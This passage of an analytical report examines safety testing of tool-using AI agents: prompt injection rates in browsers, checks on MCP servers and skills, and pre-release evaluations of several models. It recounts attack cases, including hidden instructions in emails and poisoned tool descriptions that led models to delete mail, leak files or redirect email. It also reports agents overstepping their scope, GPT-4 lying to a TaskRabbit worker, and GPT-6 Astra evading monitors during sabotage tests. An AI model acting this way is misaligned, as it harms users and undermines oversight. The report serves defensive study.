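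Such rules depend on recognising which actions are important. In a browser, sending a message, accepting a contract and closing an advertisement may all be clicks, so the agent or a separate monitor has to interpret the page before it can apply the rule. A misleading page may cause it to misjudge the action. Blocking a whole website is cruder but more dependable, because ordinary software can check the address.

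Confirmation also protects users when no attacker is involved. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their intended scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but one test does not show that users can do without a final check on payments.

### Prompt injection in the browser

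Anthropic warned about prompt injection when it first released computer use, because a screenshot can contain an attacker's instructions. Developers can't protect a browser agent by leaving out action tools, because the agent reads unfamiliar pages and acts through the same browser.

Before starting the trial of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic tested it on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. The safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2%. On a smaller set of attacks specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in parts of a page that a person cannot see, they reduced it from 35.7% to zero.

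An 11.2% success rate is high for software that can use somebody's email. If each hostile page has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n pages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each hostile page had an 11.2% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in ten pages. An ordinary user would face a much lower risk in an afternoon because most pages are harmless. But an attacker can put the same instructions on many pages, or send them to many people, at almost no cost. This helps explain why Anthropic began with only 1,000 users.

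Results have since become much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios in 2026, and no attack succeeded. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes resistance to prompt injection as the area of agent safety in which the model improved most.

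The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is between two models, so it does not show how much any particular safeguard contributed. Nor can we subtract the new zero from the 11.2% of 2025, because the tests were different. A zero also leaves some uncertainty. If the 129 scenarios had been a random sample of independent attacks, the true success rate could still have been as high as about

3 / 129 ≈ 2.3%

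at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attacks are not a random sample, since attackers can study a product and adapt to it. The result also applies to Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, and another company that builds a browser agent on the same model may not have the same protections.

In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved. The newer figures are consistent with this, but they weaken the argument that browser agents will always fail when they meet a hostile page. The remaining risk depends on how many hostile pages the agents meet and what an attacker gains from a successful attack. Both can increase as more people connect more accounts, even if the attack success rate keeps falling.

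### Personal agents in autumn 2026

OpenAI and Meta now offer personal agents that people can leave to work on their behalf. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers on its more expensive plans, and opened it to those paying $20 a month on 2 December. Fortune reported that month, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They can also do these things without waiting for a request each time.

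Confirmation works differently when an agent starts a task by itself. Someone who asks a browser agent to order groceries expects a question about the order and can compare it with the request. If the user didn't request the task, the agent's message may be the first they have heard of it, and they have to work out both whether the action is correct and why the agent proposed it.

Meta's agent, Muse, spread quickly. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is 10,000 times the number of subscribers in Anthropic's first trial of Claude for Chrome, just over a year earlier. The figure counts accounts, so it does not show how many people use Muse regularly or give it access to their email.

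## Who checks third-party tools

People who connect an agent to their accounts can rarely inspect the software behind each tool, so they depend on checks by somebody else. Three different checks are easy to confuse:

- In a code security scan, somebody searches the tool's software for flaws or hostile behaviour.
- In a listing review, the owner of a directory checks that the tool works, matches its description and follows the directory's rules.
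- In a safety evaluation of a model using the tool, testers observe what the model does once it has the tool, including when the tool returns hostile text.

A code scan of a calendar server might reveal that strangers can connect to it without a password, and a listing review would confirm that its create_event tool creates events. Neither check would show whether a model would send the user's appointments to a stranger after reading an invitation with hidden instructions.

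The official MCP registry and Anthropic's directory handle the three checks as follows:

| Where the tool appears | Code security scan | Listing review | Safety evaluation of a model using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official registry | Left to package registries and marketplaces | Ownership of the server's name; removal of malware, spam and broken servers | None in the published rules |
| Anthropic's directory: MCP servers | No security audit, even for Verified servers | Automatic policy scan; a test of each tool for the Verified label | None in the published rules |
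| Anthropic's directory: plugins that contain skills | Automatic scan of every version | Automatic validation; a human reviewer reads some versions | None in the published rules |

### The official registry

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explained in July 2026 that each registry entry gives a server's name and description and points to a package or a web address. The registry holds no code. The project verifies that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. This check makes it hard to impersonate a publisher such as Microsoft, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing a harmful server under their own name.

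The project leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm, and to the marketplaces that build on its list. This works reasonably well for local servers, because npm holds the package that users install. A remote server may have no public package. Even if its developer publishes the source code, outsiders can't easily confirm that the server runs that code. By August 2026, about half of the servers on the project's list were available only remotely.

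Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells anyone who finds a malicious server to report it to the package registry and open an issue on GitHub.

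There is a case for this approach, since the project intends the registry mainly for marketplaces, which can add their own checks. Antanavicius told the security company Socket, on the project's behalf, that the project would put off code scanning and defences against poisoned tools until after the first version. Some marketplaces do more than the registry. Docker, which makes software for running programs the same way on any machine, ties each server it builds to one exact version of the source code and uses AI agents to review updates. A user's protection therefore depends heavily on which marketplace they use.

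### Anthropic's directory

Anthropic keeps a directory of MCP servers, which it calls connectors. When a developer submits one, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. An automated process may then select connectors for closer review if they seem highly useful. In that review, people test each tool, and connectors that pass receive a "Verified" label.

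Choosing what to review by usefulness directs attention to the tools that many people will want, but a little-used connector that can delete files might never get a human review. Anthropic also warns that verification "isn't a security audit". Once connected, a Community connector's tools have the same access as those of any other connector. Users can also add a server by its address, in which case Anthropic hasn't reviewed it at all.

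Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, interfere with other tools or direct Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere. A tool may not mix reading with writing, and the directory does not accept connectors that transfer money. Developers must label each tool as read-only or destructive, because Claude can run read-only tools without asking but always asks before using a destructive one. In spring 2026, missing labels accounted for 30% of rejections, according to Anthropic.

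Part of the process relies on the developer's word. According to Anthropic, before submitting a connector, the developer confirms that they have run every tool and accepts seven policy statements, including one about prompt injection.

Once a server is listed, its developer can add or change tools by updating it, without a new submission to Anthropic. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also said there was "no scheduled re-review", but the current page no longer includes that phrase. In its directory policy, Anthropic promises "ongoing reviews" but gives no schedule, so it may check listed servers often or only after a complaint. OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT are stricter on this point, with daily scans and a hold on new tools.

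### Skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with programs for it to run. Like a tool description, a skill can steer a model with text that a stranger wrote. But because a skill consists of files, a directory of skills can keep distributing the exact copy it checked.

Anthropic accepts skills only as part of a plugin, which the developer submits from GitHub. Anthropic validates and scans every new version. A version might fail the scan because it sends data to an undisclosed destination. If the checks raise certain concerns, a human reviewer has to clear the version. Until a new version goes live, users keep receiving the last published one.

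Skills are checked more continuously than remote servers, whose tools can change without another submission. The ban on fetching instructions from elsewhere is especially important for skills because, without it, a harmless skill could pass the scan and later load different instructions from a website. Anthropic still cautions that its ability to review plugins is limited.

### Tests with hostile tools

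A safety evaluation for every server would be an enormous job, partly because a model's behaviour can depend on which other tools the user has connected. The 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026 could form

21,643 × 21,642 / 2 ≈ 234 million

different pairs. It is more practical to test models against a few hostile tools and see whether they resist that type of attack.

In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) tested for tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The attack doesn't need a hostile web page or email. In one test, a user asked for a simple addition, and the addition tool's description led the model to hand over a private file as well.

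The experiments tested ten combinations of four applications and three models, with five attempts at each attack. When the poisoned description targeted an application's built-in tools, such as its file reader, the attack succeeded every time in all seven combinations with Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-4o, it succeeded in 20% to 80% of attempts, depending on the application. Gemini sometimes identified the description's instructions as abnormal but still followed them.

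Five attempts are enough to show that an attack works but too few to reliably estimate how often it works, and Li and Gao made no broader claim. The models tested were from 2025, and some newer ones resist prompt injection much better in browser tests. The results show why a clean code scan is not enough, since a poisoned description can work even if the tool's code has no flaws.

A poisoned tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. In another test, a tool description from one server led the model to change the recipient of an email it sent through a different, legitimate server. Three of the four applications hid the details of tool calls by default, so the user would see only that the email had gone out. All four normally asked for confirmation before each call, but users could turn this off.

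One of the problems was in the code editor Cursor, not in the model's judgement. Li and Gao connected two servers to Cursor, each with a tool named send_email. Cursor always ran the tool that came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other. Cursor's developers classified this as a functional issue. Testing the model alone would have missed the problem, because the model had chosen correctly.

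### A census of the official registry

Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University examined the registry on a much larger scale in *Same Name, Different Server*, published in September 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the August snapshot, about two-thirds. A scanner searched that code for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness and flagged 2,183 servers (15.2% of those scanned), including 1,599 (11.1%) with at least one apparently serious problem.

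Scanners of this kind raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked by hand a sample of 294 warnings and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Only 165 of the warnings, or 56%, were correct. Accuracy varied greatly by type of problem: 39 of 42 warnings about servers that load outside code without specifying an exact version were correct, compared with 7 of 42 about command injection, a flaw that can let an attacker run commands on the server's machine. Two of the 120 files without warnings had a real problem.

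Kraishan used these results to correct the count for each type of weakness:

corrected share = (servers flagged / servers scanned) × share of warnings that were correct

The largest group consisted of servers that appeared to accept connections without properly checking who was connecting. For this group, the correction gives

(1,373 / 14,353) × (30 / 42) ≈ 6.8%

After the same correction for the other serious types, about 7.6% of the scanned servers had a serious weakness.

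Kraishan based that estimate on signs of weakness in the code and did not run the servers or try to break into them, so some of these weaknesses may be impossible to exploit in practice. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add problems that the scanner missed, which makes the figure conservative in that respect. One person did all the labelling, and a second rater might have judged the unclear cases differently. The published margins of error don't account for this.

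Kraishan attributes most of the serious weaknesses to careless default settings in the templates and frameworks that developers use to build servers. If that is right, a few framework developers could fix more of these weaknesses by changing the defaults than marketplaces could by reviewing thousands of servers.

GitHub stars did little to help identify safer servers, because they had almost no correlation with the number of problems. Popular servers tend to contain more code, which gives the scanner more to find. Among servers of similar size and age, though, the odds of a serious finding were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none.

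### Why published rates differ

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, very close to Kraishan's 7.6%. The agreement is largely a coincidence, because the two studies mostly counted different things. Hasan and colleagues used a general code checker, and the most common problem it found was exposed credentials, in 3.6% of servers. Kraishan rated insecure handling of credentials as a medium problem, so the 7.6% excludes it.

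Li and Gao searched the tools' own code for exploitable flaws, such as a server running input as a program, and identified 833 vulnerable servers. They had collected 67,057 entries from six registries, but the 833 came from only four of them, so dividing 833 by 67,057 gives a misleading rate. Their rates for individual registries ranged from 1.2% on MCP Store to 4.4% on MCP.so. When they checked 41 flagged servers by hand, 37 had a real flaw.

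Excluding connections without proper checks, the serious weaknesses Kraishan found add up to only about 0.7%. The census therefore gives a lower rate than Li and Gao's for the sort of flaw they looked for. The official registry may contain better code than the marketplaces did a year earlier, or Kraishan's scanner may have missed flaws that Li and Gao's caught.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers over the internet and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth for logins. The sample included only servers reachable online, where missing logins are easiest to find. The lack of OAuth is also not always a flaw, since a server may use another login method or may not need a login at all, for example if it provides public weather data.

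| Study | Servers | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | General vulnerabilities, most often exposed credentials | 7.2% |
| Li and Gao | Servers from four marketplaces | Exploitable flaws in tools' code | 1.2% to 4.4% |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | 14,353 servers in the official registry | Serious weaknesses after correction, mostly connections without proper checks | About 7.6% |
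| Padilla | Servers reachable over the internet | No OAuth login | 91.8% |

The studies disagree even more about tool poisoning. Hasan and colleagues reported it in 5.5% of servers, using a separate scanner built for MCP. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them demonstrations of the attack. Kraishan found no openly poisoned tools in 14,353 servers, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.027%, or about four servers.

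Some of the disagreement may come from what scanners count as poisoning. Li and Gao describe a tool for listing emails whose description included an instruction to use another tool to remove messages from the inbox. The developer probably meant to be helpful, but a scanner could reasonably flag any description with an instruction to call another tool. The census also could not detect well-disguised instructions, so it is good evidence that open poisoning is rare in the official registry but much weaker evidence about hidden poisoning.

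### Changes after listing

A scan describes a server on only one day, so to track changes, Kraishan compared successive registry entries for the 8,900 servers with more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the server's description or destination changed but its identifiers did not. 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host under the same name.

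These percentages leave out the 12,743 servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers had changed and 1.7% had moved to another host. Many of the silent changes were probably harmless, because even correcting a spelling mistake in a description counts as one. Descriptions changed in 36.4% of the servers with several versions. Kraishan also believes that most of the moves were routine.

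Neither the registry nor a user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. In the marketplaces that Li and Gao studied in 2025, 516 listings had GitHub addresses that a stranger could have claimed because the owners had deleted or renamed their accounts. Li and Gao also found five working GitHub credentials that developers had published by mistake, which could have allowed outsiders to alter those developers' servers. None of the exposed credentials still worked when they checked again later.

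The registry's history also has no tool definitions in any of its 72,606 version records, so it can't show when a server that reads email gains a tool for deleting email. The 51.1% may therefore understate how often servers change in ways that matter.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. Kraishan suggests that poor maintenance leads to both. If so, frequent changes could be an easy-to-check warning sign. But Bharti, who runs a commercial scanner for MCP servers, says a marketplace that rechecked servers in order of past changes would still miss part of the problem.

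### A review on the day of installation

Suppose a user reads an email server's code and tool descriptions, finds nothing wrong and installs it. How much the user can rely on that review a few days later depends on the type of installation.

If the user installed a specific version of the server on their own computer, the server's own code won't change unless they update it. Outside code that it loads could still change if the developer didn't specify exact versions of that code too. Staying on one version also carries a risk, because the user won't receive security fixes until they update.

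Many people instead set their computer to run the latest version of a server. A common npm command then fetches the newest code each time it starts the server, as Li and Gao point out. The user may therefore be running code that they have never read. With a remote server, both the code and the tool descriptions can change without a new installation.

Kraishan found that, among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and concludes that a typical review at installation is out of date the same day. That conclusion goes too far, because the calculation leaves out servers that never changed and appears to start when the developer publishes the server, which could be months before a particular user installs it. Developers also often correct small mistakes just after publication, and those corrections would count as changes.

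A move to another host may also have less effect on existing users than the census implies. In Claude, a connector keeps the address it had when the user added it, according to Anthropic. People who add it later get the new address. Other applications may handle this differently.

Kraishan recommends that applications remember the host and the exact package they first connected to, and alert the user if either changes. An application could do the same with tool names and descriptions. These measures, like OpenAI's daily scans, could miss a change that affects only a remote server's code.

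### Malicious servers and skills

In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark was secretly copying its users' emails to an outside address. The copying began with an update, so someone who had carefully reviewed an earlier version would have found nothing wrong.

A listing review could easily have missed the change, because the server still sent emails as described. A safety evaluation of the model would probably have missed it too, since the model made an ordinary tool call and the harm occurred in the server's code. A scan of the updated code had the best chance of finding it, which is a good reason to scan every version, not only the first.

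In February 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the public skill directory for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and identified 341 (about 12%) as malicious. Many led users to install software that stole passwords and other private data. Koi linked 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, so the figure mainly shows how many malicious skills one group could publish in a new directory with weak checks.

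OpenClaw accepts reports of malicious skills, misleading descriptions and undeclared requests for credentials on ClawHub. If somebody finds a security flaw in an otherwise honest skill, OpenClaw directs them to the skill's publisher, because ClawHub does not maintain or repair other people's code.

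## What was tested before release and what was connected afterwards

Third-party tools are rarely checked with the model that will call them. To know how a model behaves with tools, users depend mostly on the tests its developer arranges before release. This section compares those tests with the tools that came later for four releases between 2023 and 2026: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra. Testers connected each model to at least some tools before its public release.

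### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, it had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous abilities. The *GPT-4 System Card* covers two versions of the model, an early one with minimal safety measures and the one OpenAI released. OpenAI's staff ran their own attacks on the release version on 10 March.

The best-known tests came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became the testing organisation METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. It connected the model to a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then checked whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more and set up further copies. The tasks included carrying out a phishing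 attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding the program's traces.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at all this, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating autonomously.

In a famous episode from these tests, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC Evals later explained in *The TaskRabbit example* that it had let humans help the agent when the agent got stuck for reasons that seemed trivial. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone. But the method makes sense for a test that has to anticipate later tools, because a human helper can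 stand in for software that nobody has built yet.

ARC never had the final version of the model. According to OpenAI, the final version could work with longer texts and solve problems better, and weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions. ARC also could not fine-tune the model for the tasks. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge these risks.

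Another tester gave an early version of GPT-4 more specialised tools: a search of scientific papers, a molecule database, a web search, a program that checks whether a chemical is for sale, and one that plans how to make it. The prompt followed the *ReAct* pattern. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the tester and the model found similar chemicals for sale, and the tester ordered one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the chemical arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell why, and warned that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

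OpenAI tested GPT-4 with outside tools before release, and the chemistry tools were arguably riskier than most of the plugins it announced nine days after the release. ARC's loop was also broad, since a program that runs code on a connected server can in principle send requests to the same shopping and travel services as a plugin. But ARC was testing for self-replication, so its result has little bearing on whether a hostile web page could make ChatGPT misuse a user's email account through a plugin such as Zapier.

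OpenAI published no success rates for its red-teamers' attacks involving the plugins, but it invited researchers to contribute plugin safety tests through Evals, its open-source testing software. Meanwhile, outsiders had built Auto-GPT on the same model.

Later in 2023, ARC's team published a fuller study under its new name (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It tested four agents, each a language model with tools, on 12 tasks related to self-replication, and the agents completed only the easiest. The team had built all four agents itself, so the study did not test ChatGPT with the plugins its users had by then.

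### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded model with the same name on 22 October. The upgrade added computer use and changed the model in other ways. Anthropic reported that the October version fixed 49.0% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, up from 33.4% for the June version. It refused 89.2% of a set of toxic requests, down from 96.4%, and wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless ones, down from 11.0%. The June version's results would have been a poor guide to the October version, and Anthropic ran new safety tests.

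The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and METR assessed it independently. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public database compiled by academic researchers, lists the subjects tested as biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the effectiveness of safeguards. According to the entry, the testers reported results but did not say whether the model was safe or fit for release, and Anthropic made that judgement.

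Anthropic makes it under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards according to a model's AI Safety Level. Its own tests covered three areas:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it tested the model's knowledge and how much it could help people without expertise.
- For cyberattacks, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.
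- For autonomy, it used software engineering tasks as an early indicator.

The new model was stronger in all three areas, but Anthropic judged that none of the results called for Level 3 safeguards and kept the model at Level 2.

Anthropic's testers also ran adversarial tests on computer use. They identified large-scale account creation, mass distribution of content, evasion of age checks and abusive form filling as possible misuses, but considered none of them imminent.

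For the most extreme risks, Anthropic published arguments about computer use rather than scores from tests with the screen tool connected. It argued that being able to click and type adds little to weapons risk if the model lacks the necessary knowledge and skills. It expected computer use to help some novices run attack programs, but thought that people who needed that much help would lack the other knowledge required to pose an extreme threat. It also saw no close connection between operating a screen and the software engineering skills it used to measure autonomy.

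These arguments were reasonable for a model that still failed most OSWorld tasks. Anthropic limited its conclusion to "this level of capability" and promised further research as computer use improved. The argument about weapons applies less easily to a tool that supplies the missing knowledge, such as a specialised database or design program.

About a month later, Anthropic released MCP, and outsiders soon began publishing tools the model could use. The AI Agent Index entry lists MCP among the model's integrations, but the only safety tests it includes are from before the release. Anthropic has since published tests of newer models with tools, including the browser tests of Claude Opus 5, but those results apply to different weights.

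### ChatGPT agent

With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released a model and its tools as one product, so its testers could examine them together. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) describes a new model from the same family as o3. The model had a text browser, a visual browser, a command line with limited network access, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI described the connectors at launch as "first-party", meaning its own.

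OpenAI recognised that prompt injection could do more damage than in its earlier products because the agent had more tools at once. It tested how often the model resisted several kinds of attack, and compared the results with two versions of Operator:

| Attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
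| Stray instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data that the agent must first fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The last row comes closest to an attack across several tools, because the agent has to find the private data before it can leak it. ChatGPT agent resisted two-thirds of these attacks, a smaller share than the version of Operator built on o3. The figures are for the model without the product's filters, monitors and confirmation requests. Several security firms also tried to steal data from the agent, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

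The agent asked the user to confirm at least 99.9% of payments, permission changes and high-stakes messages, where confirmation mattered most. Across all actions that required confirmation, it asked 91% of the time, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test.

#### The tests for biological risk

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the agent through ChatGPT itself, using a version without the usual refusals. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent did no better than o3 on virology questions that depended less on searching. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and the agent had a new model as well as new tools. Still, the results suggest that much of the improvement came from the agent's ability to find and combine sources.

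The product also changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent began to answer after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, instead of running long chains of searches and code. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's, so those results probably understate what the finished product could do.

OpenAI ran a separate study with people who had no background in biology. They took one quiz with ordinary search engines and one with ChatGPT agent. On one subject, average scores were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it; on the other, they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

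In some other tests, the agent had fewer tools than the product. For its hacking challenges, OpenAI focused on results without web browsing, because the model might otherwise have looked up published solutions. The score therefore better reflects the model's own skill but is less representative of the product. The agent still had a computer with standard hacking software, and it performed about as well as o3.

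#### The verdict and the later additions

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. A High rating means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and described the rating as precautionary, reasoning that several small improvements in successive models can add up to a large one. According to Fortune (2025), this was the first OpenAI product with that rating for biological risk. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised both the precaution and the extent of the outside testing.

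The rating led to further safeguards. Automated monitors scanned users' messages, the agent's tool calls and its final answers for dangerous biological content. Such monitoring can still work when somebody connects a new tool, because it does not depend on a fixed list of tools.

OpenAI wrote that it might revisit three of the other launch protections. It had switched off ChatGPT's memory, restricted the command line to downloading images and certain datasets, and made users watch while the agent worked on sensitive sites.

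Over the rest of 2025, OpenAI added a Google Calendar connection and apps from outside companies to ChatGPT, though some of these may not have worked in agent mode. It also launched the Atlas browser, but had not published a separate system card for it by the end of the year.

### GPT-6 Astra

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was testing a general model with many of the tools that had been connected after release in 2023 and 2024. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes tests in ChatGPT conversations with plugins connected and in simulated workplaces where the model used a browser, email, messaging, project management and sales software.

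The workplace tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI added the confirmation rules that users get by default, the rates fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. Even with those rules, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant cases. That is high for software with access to a bank card, although OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes.

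Gray Swan tested Astra against 1,810 prompt injection attacks involving coding, tools and computer use. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had retired two older prompt injection tests, one for connectors and one for search and function calling, because recent models did too well on them for the scores to be informative.

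Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI said that "with the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating is based on what the model could do with suitable tools, including ones that ordinary users may not have, so it is less likely to become outdated than a rating based on one product's tools.

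OpenAI responded with stricter safeguards, including automated monitoring whenever outside users run Astra with tools. Like the biology monitors in ChatGPT agent, this monitoring covers tools that are added later. It cannot fully replace testing, because Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage.

#### The appendix on dots

On 29 September, 26 days after the release, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, each with its own cloud computer. It also added an appendix about them to the system card. OpenAI compared the same model in the Dots and Codex scaffolds, which helps separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

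One test simulated a busy inbox. In each of 100 runs, the agent received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks that tried to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None succeeded. The emails within a run are not independent, so counting runs is safer than counting emails. With no successes in 100 runs, the true rate could still be up to about 3% of runs, if each inbox had faced the same kind of attack.

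Human testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation rules and repeated some of the tests. It launched while still working on known vulnerabilities. It judged these hard to exploit because they usually required elaborate preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

Another test covered long-running work. The agent received a first task, several related ones and then a final task, and its permissions often changed along the way without being explicitly announced. It moderately overstepped its limits in 8.6% of cases with five tasks in between and in 19.7% with ten, an increase that a test of single requests would not have shown. OpenAI saw no severe violations, and some of the moderate ones were as minor as an unrequested edit to a shared document.

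OpenAI did not publish new tests of biological or hacking ability for Dots. It carried over Astra's ratings, High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity, and checked that its misuse filters worked about as well in the new scaffold. Critical is the highest rating, so a new hacking test could not have raised it. The biology rating could still have gone up, so carrying it over depends more on the assumption that persistence and extra tools add little.

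Outside companies can keep adding plugins to ChatGPT. The system card's change log for September lists the new appendix, two smaller models and several corrections, but no tests of newly added third-party tools.

### How many agents come with published safety tests

These four cases come from two companies that publish unusually detailed safety reports. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is broader. It records what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, including chat assistants, browser agents and business platforms.

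The AI Agent Index found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of its 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The index's website puts 13 agents at the frontier of autonomy, meaning they can do the most without supervision, and developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent for only four of those.

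Twenty of the 30 agents supported MCP. Since 25 had no published internal safety results, the two groups must overlap by at least

20 + 25 − 30 = 15

agents. At least half of the agents in the index could therefore connect to MCP servers while their developers published no safety results for them.

Companies may have run tests without publishing them. HubSpot, for example, hired a security firm to try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues used public information and gave the companies four weeks to correct it, but only four companies responded with substantive comments.

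The index also leaves out tests of the underlying model. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish such tests. Companies that build on these models benefit from that work, and evaluators can concentrate on a small number of models. But these companies usually don't publish tests of the model together with their own scaffold and tools. For example, Perplexity's browser Comet could finish a task with almost no opportunity for the user to intervene, yet the researchers found neither a safety evaluation of the agent nor any outside testing. Security researchers had already shown in 2025 that malicious web pages could pass commands to it.

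### The four releases compared

Only Dots, OpenAI's own product, had detailed test scores published when they were added to a model already on the market.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ChatGPT agent | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 14 March 2023 | June 2024; upgraded 22 October 2024 | 17 July 2025 | 3 September 2026 |
| **Version tested** | ARC had earlier versions; OpenAI also tested the release version | The upgraded October model | Pre-release versions, some without refusals; the product changed during one test | Astra, mostly without the product's outer safeguards |
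| **Tools given to testers** | Code-running loop; chemistry and purchasing tools | Computer use; software engineering and hacking tasks | Browsers, command line and connectors in the product; no web browsing in some tests | Plugins, browser, computer use and simulated workplace software |
| **Verdict** | Probably not yet able to replicate autonomously; more experiments needed | Safety Level 2 still applied | High biological and chemical capability, as a precaution | Critical cybersecurity capability; High biological and chemical capability |
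| **Connected later, and by whom** | Plugins (OpenAI and outside companies); Auto-GPT (an independent developer) | MCP (Anthropic); MCP servers (anyone) | Calendar connection (OpenAI) and apps (outside companies) in ChatGPT; agent mode in Atlas (OpenAI) | Dots (OpenAI); further plugins (outside companies) |
| **New test published** | Plugin red-teaming, without success rates; a separate study of agents by METR | None listed in the AI Agent Index entry | No separate system card for Atlas by the end of 2025 | Behaviour and security tests for Dots; no new tests of biological or hacking ability |

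## What a new tool changes in an unchanged model

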